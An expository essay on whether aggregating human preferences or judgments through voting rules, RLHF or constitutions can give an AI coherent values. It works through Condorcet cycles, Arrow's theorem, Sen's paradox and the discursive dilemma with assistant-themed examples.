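# Why aggregating human preferences may not yield a coherent agent with values of its own

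## What it means for an AI to have coherent values of its own

Companies that build AI assistants have to decide how those assistants behave where people disagree, such as how frankly to talk about religion or whether to write a sexual scene on request. Some proposals would let the public decide. A developer collects many people's preferences or moral judgments, combines them by voting, averaging or training, and gives the result to the machine as its values. Economists and political theorists have long studied how to combine opinions, under the name of social choice theory. Applying it to machines raises a further question because an AI assistant, unlike an election result, gives people advice.

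For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and gave each of them between five and twenty prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then looked for places where the crowd's rankings differed from its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and drafted changes. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible.

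In a simplified case, a developer asks a thousand people how an assistant should behave and trains it on their answers. A user then asks whether to report a colleague who pads his expenses, and the assistant gives a firm reply. It is unclear whose view that is. Most of the thousand people may hold it, or none of them may. It may also be the assistant's own view, if an assistant can have one. OpenAI's participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, so none of them had to check whether the answers fitted together.

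### Opinions, rules and coherence

A preference ranks one thing above another, such as a blunt answer above a gentle one. A judgment accepts or rejects a claim, such as "an assistant may write campaign speeches". In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) distinguish two kinds of moral judgment. Evaluative judgments concern what matters in a situation and how much, while deontic judgments classify acts as permissible, forbidden or obligatory. Their example is a moderation program that must decide whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph. Someone who considers the picture historically important, or worries that it shows a naked child, is making an evaluative judgment. Someone who concludes that the program ought to leave the picture up is making a deontic one. Because deontic judgments depend on evaluative ones, the two kinds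 can conflict.

A profile is a list of each person's opinion. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe each rank the same four answers, their three rankings make up the profile. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns a profile into one collective opinion, such as "the answer with the most first places wins". In symbols, if ≻ᵢ is the ranking of person i, the profile of n people is (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ), and the rule is a function f that assigns a single output to every such profile. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* uses the term social welfare function if the output is a complete ranking for the group, and social choice function if it is only a winner. An assistant needs only a winner to answer one prompt, but if we say it has values, we expect at least an ordering that stays consistent from one prompt to the next.

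Coherence is freedom from internal conflict. Coherent preferences contain no cycles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has a cycle, and so cannot name a favourite. Coherent judgments contain no contradictions, such as holding that all lying is wrong, that flattery is lying, and that flattery is fine. Coherent choices over time contain no predictable reversals, such as resolving every evening to get up at six and staying in bed every morning. Coherence does not make someone good, since a bigot can be entirely coherent and decent people often aren't.

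Preferences are also not quite the same as values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most work on aligning AI treats preferences as an adequate stand-in for human values, but that people construct their preferences from underlying reasons and values. The participant who ranked the blunt answer first may care about honesty or may just have been in a hurry, and the ranking would be the same in both cases. An assistant could therefore match every ranking in the survey and still miss what people cared about, which would show up only on a new prompt. OpenAI's written explanations recover some of the lost information, though someone still has to interpret them.

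### What an agent needs

On the minimal account, which Christian List sets out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an agent meets three conditions. It represents how things are, it represents how it would like them to be, and it can act on those goals in light of its picture of the world. A person who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and walks to the kitchen meets all three. None of these conditions requires a biological body or feelings. List counts firms, courts and states as agents, along with animals and some robots, and suggests regarding an organised group as an AI system that runs on social hardware.

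Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, proposed testing whether something is an agent by seeing whether treating it as one helps to predict what it will do. For Dennett, passing this test is enough to make it an agent, while List takes it only as good evidence that the three conditions hold. An assistant that books a journey, notices that a connection has sold out and tries another route does fairly well on this test, because its behaviour is far easier to predict from its goal than from its arithmetic. But that goal, getting the traveller to Lisbon, came from the user. The opinions of the thousand survey participants might work as further goals that steer the assistant whatever the task, or they might be only a pattern in how it answers questions that resemble the survey's.

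List stresses that moral agency requires more than agency alone. A moral agent can recognise moral reasons, act on them and be answerable for what it does. A chess program has a goal and an accurate representation of the board, but it cannot recognise a child opponent's distress as a reason to act. Philosophers disagree about what answerability requires, for companies as well as machines.

### Two routes into a language model

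A language model first learns to continue text, much of it from the internet. Developers then adjust it to behave like an assistant, drawing on people's opinions about its answers, given either as comparisons or as written principles.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an assistant using people's comparisons of answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version. The developer gathers sample answers to a prompt, and people look at two at a time and pick the better one by some standard, such as helpfulness. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a second neural network, to give each answer a score. This training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible, so that an answer people usually picked scores above the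 ones they passed over. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers.

Fitting a reward model assumes that everyone's choices reflect one true scoring, plus some noise. If the choices come from people who want different things, fitting the model also aggregates their preferences, although nobody chose it for that purpose. Conitzer and colleagues call the result "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

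In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a model does most of the judging. In the 2022 version, the model answers a prompt and then revises its answer to fit a principle from the list. After several rounds with different principles, the developer uses the final version as a training example. A model then reads a prompt, some of the principles and two candidate answers, and the developer records the probability it assigns to each choice. Those probabilities replace human comparisons in fitting a reward model, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF.

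Anthropic, the company that developed the method, has since moved from a list of standalone principles to a long document that explains its reasons. Its model Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and sample responses, and to rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train later models. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the current document, considers its use in producing and grading training data more important than any use as instructions (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026). He also observes that writing a constitution forces a company to look at all the behaviour it wants at once, which reveals tensions between commitments. Writing one doesn't remove those tensions, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect *Claude’s Constitution* to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases".

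A company can write the principles itself or ask the public for them, as Anthropic did in its 2023 experiment Collective Constitutional AI. Either way, much of the combining of opinions happens before training, when people settle on a text. More happens, less visibly, when a model interprets a vague sentence in that text. In its survey, for example, OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with the Model Spec by having a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and it acknowledged that the result would depend on which model it used. The survey also combined rankings with written principles, because it used the rankings to produce edits to a document. Depending on the variant, either a model or a researcher looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording.

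### Three choices that come first

Somebody has to decide whose opinions count, how to measure them and how to combine them before either route can produce anything. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) calls these choices standing, measurement and aggregation. He illustrates the first two with a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive.

If a self-driving car learns only from its passengers, other people affected by its pollution get no say. Its designer has to decide whose preferences count, including whether to count those of children (about a quarter of the world's population is under 15), people not yet born, and animals. The designer also has to decide how to measure preferences. Suppose a passenger is an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A car that learns from her driving will learn to speed, while one that learns from her answers to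 a questionnaire will learn to save energy. Either could plausibly reflect her real view, so the designer has to choose. Some theorists would use what she would want after full reflection, but then someone has to decide how long she should reflect and whether she should do it alone or with others.

Combining the opinions also requires choosing a rule, and the opinions themselves don't determine which one to use. Suppose ten people rank three answers. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, B, A. If the answer with the most first places wins, the result is A, even though six of the ten people put it last. A rule that compares the answers two at a time picks B from the same rankings, because B beats A by six to four and C by seven to three.

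Baum's main point is that designers can't "let the AI figure it out". Participants in a process can change who takes part in it, but the process has to start with somebody. Women, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. In OpenAI's exercise, these decisions looked ordinary. Participants had to read English, about a third of them lived in the United States, the company chose the prompts and the candidate answers, and internal reviewers decided which proposals went into the Spec. Anyone who objects to one of these decisions would have to propose another in its place.

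Conitzer and colleagues believe that social choice theory can help developers make such decisions on principle instead of by accident. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik reply that picking an aggregation rule is still a moral decision, and that leaving morality to a crowd moves the hard questions elsewhere, often where they are less visible. These positions seem compatible, since a designer can use the theory to learn what each rule gives up but must still decide which loss to accept. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers a political consequence of aggregation. If AI systems copy society's values, anyone who wants to change the systems has a reason to try to influence those values first.

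### Three claims that are easy to run together

Doubts about giving an AI the combined values of a group rest on three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is about what an aggregation rule can produce, which mathematics can show. The second is about how consistent a trained model is, which experiments can show. The third is about whose values the model has, which neither the mathematics nor those experiments settle.

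One claim is that an aggregate can contain a cycle or a contradiction even when every contributor's views are coherent. For a person relying on the assistant, the practical danger is that its advice will depend on how she words her question, or on which question she asks first. Somebody who understood the inconsistency could exploit it to steer the assistant. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge this worry and point out that the theory used to identify such inconsistencies also offers ways to prevent them.

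To stay consistent, an aggregate of people's preferences must sometimes give a verdict that most of those people reject. A developer may then have to choose between an assistant that is consistent and one that follows the public on every question. A user who trusts the consistent assistant because it "reflects what people think" may get an answer that most people reject, and she won't be able to tell from the reply.

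Consistency alone does not make values an agent's own. A penal code can be free of contradictions without being an agent, and a pollster can accurately report what the country thinks about euthanasia without having an opinion on it. The assistant's values came from other people, but so did everyone's, so their origin can't be the whole objection. List remarks that parents help make a person who she is, yet she is still an agent distinct from them. Askell and colleagues look for the difference in reflection. They hope that Claude will examine its values, endorse them and come to find them "truly its own", and they suspect that imposed values are brittle and may fail under pressure or be rationalised away. This is a conjecture drawn from how people behave. If it also holds for machines, the user will notice the difference when she argues hard for something she shouldn't be given, or brings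 a case that none of the thousand people considered.

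## Majority preferences that run in a circle

A novelist asks an assistant for its opinion of her manuscript, which isn't good. The assistant's developer has drafted three replies: a blunt verdict (A), a gentle verdict (B) and a polite refusal to judge (C). The developer asks three people to rank them. Ana values honesty but thinks even a softened verdict is better than none, so she ranks them A, B, C. Ben worries about the novelist's feelings and ranks them B, C, A. Chloe thinks machines shouldn't judge art, but that if one does, it should be frank, so she ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent. The developer then compares the replies in pairs, counting how many people prefer each one.

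| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Ana, Chloe | Ben |
| B against C | Ana, Ben | Chloe |
| C against A | Ben, Chloe | Ana |

When three people rank replies A, B and C, majorities of two to one can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called a Condorcet cycle, in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the group then can't choose rationally, because it has no best option even though each person has one. Whichever reply the developer picks, two of the three people would have preferred the same other reply. A better voting rule can't change this, because the majorities follow from the people's rankings.

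### What a cycle does to an agent that acts on it

Suppose the developer puts the replies to a vote two at a time and drops the loser each time. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B. The reply that sits out the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order decides which reply wins.

An assistant that followed these majorities could also lose money, like the candidate with circular preferences in an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In 1955, a dean offers him three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in prestige is worth a small loss of pay, but he prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. Starting with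 A, he pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

Suppose an assistant is booking a holiday flat for Ana, Ben and Chloe, who rank three flats just as they ranked the replies, and it accepts any swap that a majority wants. If the fees are too small to change anyone's mind about a swap, the assistant makes the same three trades, each with majority support. Afterwards, all three people would rather have kept flat A and the $60.

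A trader who looks ahead can avoid losing money in this version. He can see that he would accept the third swap, so making the second would leave him with A and less money. He prefers C to that, so he makes the first swap and stops. Gustafsson therefore changes the setup. The candidate holds A, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one. The dean first asks for a small fee to leave him with A. If he refuses, the dean offers B, and if he refuses that too, C. He would accept the last offer, since he prefers C to A. Knowing this, he would accept B when the dean offered it, since he prefers B to C. His choice at the start is therefore between B and A minus the fee. He prefers the latter, so he pays the fee, even though he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

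Some philosophers answer that he should resolve in advance to refuse and then stick to it. Gustafsson thinks the problems with this approach become plain once it is spelled out. An assistant faces a further problem, because its resolve would have to come from somewhere other than the majority preferences it was built to follow.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example defeats one rule, majority voting on pairs. The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, approached the matter from the other end by listing what one might want from a rule and asking which rules qualify. Suppose that a finite number of people rank at least three options, with ties allowed, and that a rule f turns each profile of their rankings into a collective one. Arrow proved that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

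- Unrestricted domain: f gives a result for every possible profile of complete and transitive individual rankings.
- Collective ordering: the result is always complete, so that it compares any two options (perhaps as a tie), and transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
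- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone's preference between x and y is the same in two profiles, the collective ranking of x and y is the same in both, whatever people think of other options.
- No dictator: there is no person d such that, in every profile, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever d strictly prefers x to y.

Majority voting on pairs fails only the ordering condition.

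In the proof, a group is decisive if, for any options x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, regardless of how everyone else ranks them. The whole population is decisive by the Pareto condition. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive groups until it reaches a single person.

The proof begins by showing that a group that can decide one pair against everyone else's wishes can decide every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y and everyone outside it prefers y to x. Now suppose the members rank x above y and y above a third option z, while the outsiders rank y above both x and z. The collective ranking then puts x above y by assumption, and y above z because everyone prefers y to z. By transitivity, it puts x above z. This holds however the outsiders rank x against z, and by independence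 only people's preferences between x and z can affect that comparison. So the group can impose x over z whatever the outsiders prefer. Repeating the argument with other pairs extends this power to every pair, which makes the group decisive.

Suppose a decisive group is divided into Reds and Blues, and people hold Condorcet's rankings. The Reds rank x, y, z, the Blues rank y, z, x, and everyone else ranks z, x, y. Reds and Blues both prefer y to z, so the collective ranking has y above z. If it also has x above z, the Reds have prevailed on that pair against everyone else, which makes them decisive. If it doesn't, z is at least level with x, and since y is above z, y must be above x. Only the Blues prefer y to x, so they are decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the division eventually leaves one decisive person, a dictator.

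### Ways out, and what they cost

A developer that can rely on people's opinions following some pattern doesn't need a rule that works for every profile. Suppose the replies differ only in bluntness. People's opinions are single-peaked if each person has a favourite degree of bluntness and likes replies less the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting on single-peaked opinions always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby wants it warm, with hot as his second choice. Warm porridge beats each alternative by two votes to one.

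Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that Condorcet's three rankings are not single-peaked however one lines up the options. With three options on a line, nobody with single-peaked opinions ranks the middle one last, but in Condorcet's profile every option is somebody's last choice. Here, Chloe's ranking doesn't fit a line ordered by bluntness, because she also cares about whether the machine should judge at all. The developer can't forbid her to care about that. Discussion sometimes brings opinions closer to a common line, but it may also raise new considerations.

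The Borda count accepts every profile but violates independence. Each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, and the options are ranked by their total points, so the result can't contain a cycle. *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example of the violation. Sixty per cent of voters rank three options A, B, C and forty per cent rank them B, C, A. For every hundred voters, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins. If C is removed, A beats B by sixty to forty, even though no voter has changed their mind about A or B.

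Which of two replies from an assistant ranks higher could therefore depend on what else is on the list, and in OpenAI's survey the company drew up the list. Voters can also exploit the rule by insincerely ranking their favourite's closest rival last. When critics raised this, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people.

Theorists disagree about how much losing independence matters. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that the condition would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Bush against Gore in the 2000 American election, even though Nader was on the ballot. Iain McLean defends the condition, arguing that rules without it are open to gross manipulation. Stanford's textbook chapter describes a weaker condition that the Borda count does meet. It lets the choice between two options depend on how many other options each voter ranks between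 them, but not on which ones.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to combine rankings without dictators, oligarchies or vetoes has to weaken independence. Many rules do this, and their results differ. In one profile of 23 voters with a majority cycle, the Borda count gives the ranking C, B, A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, gives A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, gives B, C, A. A coherent ranking is therefore easy to get, but each of these three has a different winner.

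Developers could also ask people for more than a ranking. If people grade each reply on a scale from excellent to terrible, a developer can order the replies by their median grades. For an odd number of people, this method meets Arrow's conditions as restated for grades, but it depends on people meaning much the same thing by "good". Measuring how strongly people feel would provide still more information, if one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's.

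One could also relax the requirement that collective preferences be fully transitive. Strict preferences would still have to be transitive but ties would not, so a group could be indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, and still prefer x to z. This rules out cycles. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, the rule must be an oligarchy, in which some set of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can block a collective preference that goes against her own. If the set is small, a few people rule, and if it includes everyone, the group prefers one thing to another only when nobody prefers the reverse. In that second case, Ana, Ben and Chloe would be collectively indifferent among all three replies, so asking them would not help the developer choose one.

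### Preferences about other people's business

The economist Amartya Sen found in 1970 that cycles can arise even without majority voting. His liberal paradox requires only respect for unanimous preferences and a small private sphere for at least two people. It doesn't require independence or a complete collective ranking. Stanford's chapter uses a version of Sen's example, in which two people, Prude and Lewd, have one scandalous book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than leave it to Lewd. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

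If Prude may decide about his own reading, nobody reading the book ranks above Prude reading it. If Lewd may decide about his, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the rankings form a circle. The conflict comes from what the chapter calls nosy preferences, which are preferences about what happens to other people. Surveys about AI behaviour collect many such preferences. Someone who says whether an assistant should write a sexual scene on request is mostly expressing a view about what strangers may read. A developer that leaves such matters to the individual user may therefore have to overrule a preference that everyone in the survey shares.

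### How often majorities cycle

If three voters each pick one of the six strict rankings of three options at random, there are 216 equally likely profiles. Twelve of them produce a cycle, because Condorcet's three rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, and so can the three rankings that produce a cycle in the opposite direction. The chance of a cycle is therefore one in 18, or about 5.6 per cent. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) puts the figure for very large groups at 8.77 per cent. The risk grows with the number of options. With four options and a large group, the chance that no option beats all the others is about 17.5 per cent, and among ten options there are 120 sets of three in which a cycle could appear.

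People's opinions aren't random, though. In another model, voters and candidates have positions in a space of opinions, and the voters cluster around its centre in a bell curve. The chance of a cycle then falls towards zero as the electorate grows.

Evidence to decide between these models was long scarce, because most ballots record only a first choice. Song reports that researchers published 47 empirical studies between 1955 and 2010, covering 265 elections. Surveys offer far more data, and Song used German polls from 1977 to 2019, in which people scored politicians from −5 to 5, to work out who would beat whom. Of 181,579 sets of three politicians, 206 produced a cycle, about one in 881. Song also reviews film ratings by Netflix users, which gave rates of around one in 2,000.

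Barbaro and Kurella used surveys that followed 253 elections in 59 countries. A cycle left no candidate who beat all the others in only one of them, Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented voters. They found five cycles among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates. In the same data, 93.4 per cent of Borda winners also beat every rival one to one, so choosing between the Borda count and one-to-one majority contests would seldom have changed the winner. Cycles do occur in large electorates, but far less often than random rankings would suggest. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll on whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister.

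Barbaro and Kurella attribute this to ideology. People mostly favour parties close to their own position, so few of them rank a party in the middle last. Majorities can avoid a cycle even when some people don't follow this pattern. In the Netherlands in 2017, about 20 per cent of respondents didn't have single-peaked opinions of three closely matched parties, but they weren't enough to create a cycle. Majorities can also form an order when opinions don't fit on one line, as they did in about half of the elections, where it took three dimensions to describe people's ratings.

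This considerably weakens the worry that a developer who asks the public about a few options will run into a cycle. The implications for the whole range of an assistant's behaviour are less clear. Voters choose among a few parties they know, whereas an assistant has countless possible replies. A person comparing those replies may judge one pair by honesty and the next by tone.

### Must a group have coherent preferences at all?

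In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, the economist James Buchanan (1954) criticised Arrow for demanding coherence from groups, when that kind of rationality belongs to individuals. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, argued that ranking collective choices against some social goal makes little sense unless one thinks of society as an organism. Buchanan even came to see instability as a merit, because today's losers may win next time if majorities keep shifting. In an essay that Econlib (2013) quotes, he warned that a settled majority decision would mean "the permanent imposition of the majority’s will on the outvoted minority".

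That argument defends a parliament well, because no member need hold a cyclic preference and the parliament can repeal a law a year after passing it. The argument is much weaker when a developer turns the result into one system that acts. The assistant has to send the novelist one reply, and it holds one booking at a time. Whoever sells it the swaps will profit whether or not society is an organism. The people outvoted in a training survey also get no later vote unless the developer chooses to hold another survey.

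In the second edition of his book, Arrow defended transitivity without treating the group as a person. He argued that if group preferences aren't transitive, the choice depends on the path taken to reach it. This argument avoids Buchanan's criticism but supports a weaker condition than Arrow wanted. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1973 that choices can be independent of the path even if only strict preferences are transitive, and this weaker condition is the one that leads to oligarchy.

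Buchanan has a strong argument against describing a rule's output as what the public wants. When majority preferences cycle, the public has no collective ranking, so the ranking comes from the developer's choice of rule.

A single decision-maker can have incoherent preferences too. In 1954 Kenneth May offered an explanation for the cycles that experimenters had found in individual people's preferences. Someone who prefers whichever option is better on most criteria can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as a majority of three voters can. An assistant that counted principles in this way could do the same. The philosopher Susan Hurley answered that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. A method for weighing moral criteria therefore doesn't have to handle every conceivable combination of rankings, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it.

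### What the theorems imply for RLHF

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's and Sen's results to RLHF, treating the people who compare a model's outputs as voters. Mishra concludes that no voting rule can align AI systems universally through a democratic process, and that any model trained this way will violate some users' private ethical preferences.

Arrow's theorem supports a narrower claim. It concerns rules that must work for every possible combination of individual rankings, a condition that Mishra leaves out of the list of axioms. Without that condition, Mishra's version of the theorem is false, because majority voting can satisfy all the other axioms when an odd number of people have varied but single-peaked preferences. One of Mishra's examples contains a cycle, though the paper doesn't mention it. Thirty per cent of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3,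 while 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. So 55 per cent prefer output 1 to output 2, 75 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 per cent prefer 3 to 1. This is a real problem for a developer with those raters, though it might not arise with different ones.

Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem doesn't work. Two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra finds an inconsistency between respecting the raters' private choices and respecting what they agree on. But the second rater's ranking satisfies both demands. It fits the private choices as Mishra assigns them, and it puts "complicated" above "fascist", the only comparison on which the raters agree. Sen's theorem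 still holds, as the case of Prude and Lewd shows.

Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users. Disclosure is a good idea because three reasonable rules can produce three different winners from the same 23 rankings. Narrower groups help only if their members' opinions are more orderly, since majority preferences can form a cycle with as few as three people.

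Neither theorem shows that a particular trained model is incoherent. A model is trained on one set of opinions with one procedure, and that procedure may have avoided a cycle by overruling a majority or by letting the list of candidate answers affect the result. Only testing the model can show whether its own choices run in a circle.

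## Majority judgments that contradict one another

Majority judgments can also contradict one another when people answer yes-or-no questions instead of ranking options. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable exactly when the contract was valid and he broke its terms. The first judge accepts both claims and finds him liable. The second thinks the contract was valid but that he kept to it. The third thinks he broke its terms but that it was never valid. Two of the three judges accept each claim, yet two of the three find him not liable.

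In *The Many as One* (2004), the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager record the court's view of liability as "Y / N". The answer is yes if one applies the law to the majority's findings, and no if one counts the judges' verdicts. Lawyers call this conflict the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager had already noticed in *Unpacking the Court* (1986) that a court will behave consistently from case to case if each of its judges does, but that its decisions may not form a coherent body of law, even if each judge's views are coherent.

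*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that the problem also arises outside courts. In one example, the employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different one of these premises, so every premise wins by two votes to one. If those votes settled the matter, the company would give up the pay rise even though every worker opposes doing so.

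Majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent, a problem Pettit called the discursive dilemma. It happens because a different majority supports each premise, and few people may belong to all of those majorities. This can occur even when no vote is close. If a conclusion rests on ten premises and a different tenth of the public rejects each one, every premise has 90 per cent support but nobody accepts the conclusion.

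### An assistant whose reasons point the other way

A woman who has just learned that she has a serious illness asks an assistant how long people with it usually live. The developer has asked Ana, Ben and Chloe how the assistant should handle such questions. They all agree that it should withhold an answer if and only if the answer would do serious harm (P) and preventing that harm outranks the user's wish to know (Q). Ana accepts both P and Q. Ben accepts P but rejects Q, because he thinks an adult is entitled to hear the figures. Chloe rejects P, because she thinks the woman would cope. But she accepts Q, and would want the assistant to withhold the answer if the harm were serious.

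| | P: serious harm? | Q: does preventing it outrank her wish? | Withhold the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An assistant that followed all three majorities would give the woman the figures. If asked, it would also tell her that they were likely to do her serious harm and that preventing such harm mattered more than her wish to know. Those reasons would support withholding the figures it had just given her. In Baum and Slavkovik's terms, its evaluative judgments would conflict with its deontic one.

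The developer could ask only about the conclusion, which is what the woman cares about, if the assistant had to answer just one question on one occasion. But an assistant also has to explain itself and answer questions that no rater saw, so it needs the reasons as well as the verdict. List and Pettit make a similar point about political parties, churches and companies, which have to justify what they do to members and outsiders by appealing to principles.

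If each of three raters chose at random among the four combinations of answers to P and Q, 6 of the 64 possible profiles, or about 9 per cent, would produce this contradiction. In a very large group of such raters, the rate would be about 25 per cent, nearly three times the rate of Condorcet cycles among three options. As with cycles, the rates for real opinions may be very different.

### List and Pettit's theorem

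Majority voting is only one rule, and List and Pettit asked whether another would do better. Suppose at least two people judge a set of propositions that includes P, Q, the claim that both are true (P∧Q) and the denial of that claim, ¬(P∧Q). In the assistant's case, P∧Q amounts to "withhold". A person's judgments are complete if, for each proposition, she accepts either it or its negation. They are consistent if she never accepts both. They are deductively closed if she accepts every proposition on the list that follows from the ones she accepts. List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule can guarantee collective judgments with all three properties while meeting these conditions:

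- Universal domain: the rule accepts every profile in which each person's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgments with one another.
- Systematicity: if exactly the same people accept one proposition as accept another, the group accepts both or neither, and a given pattern of votes has the same effect in every profile.

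In the proof, systematicity means that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which people accept it. Anonymity means that it can't matter who those people are, so the verdict depends only on how many there are. If two propositions have equal numbers of supporters, the group must therefore accept both or neither.

Now suppose a group has an odd number of members, at least three. Person 1 accepts P and Q, person 2 accepts only P, and person 3 accepts only Q. Any further members come in pairs, in which one accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both. Persons 1 and 2 support P, persons 1 and 3 support Q, and persons 2 and 3 support ¬(P∧Q). Half of the remaining members also support each proposition. The three propositions have equal support, so the group must accept all of them or none.

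The group can't accept all three of P, Q and ¬(P∧Q), because deductive closure would also commit it to P∧Q, which contradicts ¬(P∧Q). But it must accept at least one of them, because if it doesn't accept ¬(P∧Q), completeness requires it to accept P∧Q, and deductive closure then requires it to accept P.

For an even number of people, List and Pettit adjust the same pattern so that exactly half accept P∧Q and the other half accept ¬(P∧Q). The group must again accept both propositions or neither, so its judgments are either inconsistent or incomplete.

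The argument doesn't depend on majority rule, so it also rules out two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and even rules that favour minorities. In the assistant's case, any rule that meets the three conditions must determine whether two supporters out of three are enough for the assistant to accept a claim. If they are, the assistant contradicts itself. Otherwise, its view is incomplete.

### What later theorems add

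Systematicity is the hardest condition to defend, because it requires a developer to treat a factual question about harm the same way as a question about priorities. The economist Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, thinks there is little reason to accept it except that many voting rules satisfy it. Later theorists replaced it with independence, which requires only that the group's judgment of a proposition depend on nothing but people's judgments of that proposition. They also weakened anonymity, requiring only that no one person be a dictator, and added a requirement that the group accept any proposition that everyone accepts.

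The result, which Mongin calls the canonical theorem, identifies exactly which sets of questions make these demands incompatible. It uses minimally inconsistent sets, which are sets of propositions that contradict one another but become consistent if any one is removed. P, Q and "don't withhold" form such a set, given the raters' agreement about when to withhold. One proposition conditionally entails another if, together with other propositions in the set, it implies the second. For example, P conditionally entails "withhold" because P and Q together imply it.

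In one version of the theorem, every rule that meets the demands is a dictatorship if the questions have two properties. The first is that chains of conditional entailment lead from every proposition to every other. The second is that negating two members of some minimally inconsistent set makes it consistent. With three or more people, if the questions lack either property, some non-dictatorial rule meets the demands.

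So it matters whether Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on the link between the premises and the conclusion. If they take it for granted, the chains can lead from a yes to a no but never from a no to a yes. Denying P leads to not withholding, for example, but nothing leads from there to accepting P. One rule that then works is to answer no to every question unless everyone says yes. The assistant would hold that the harm isn't serious and that preventing it wouldn't outrank the woman's wish, and it would give her the figures. The rule is consistent and has no dictator, but any one rater can veto any yes. It breaks systematicity because it treats a yes differently from a no.

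If the raters also vote on the link, the chains form closed loops and dictatorship is the only method left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the court's questions as an example of a set that forces dictatorship, but under these conditions that is true only if the judges also vote on the law. A public consultation about an assistant would probably put such links to a vote, since people disagree about when to withhold information.

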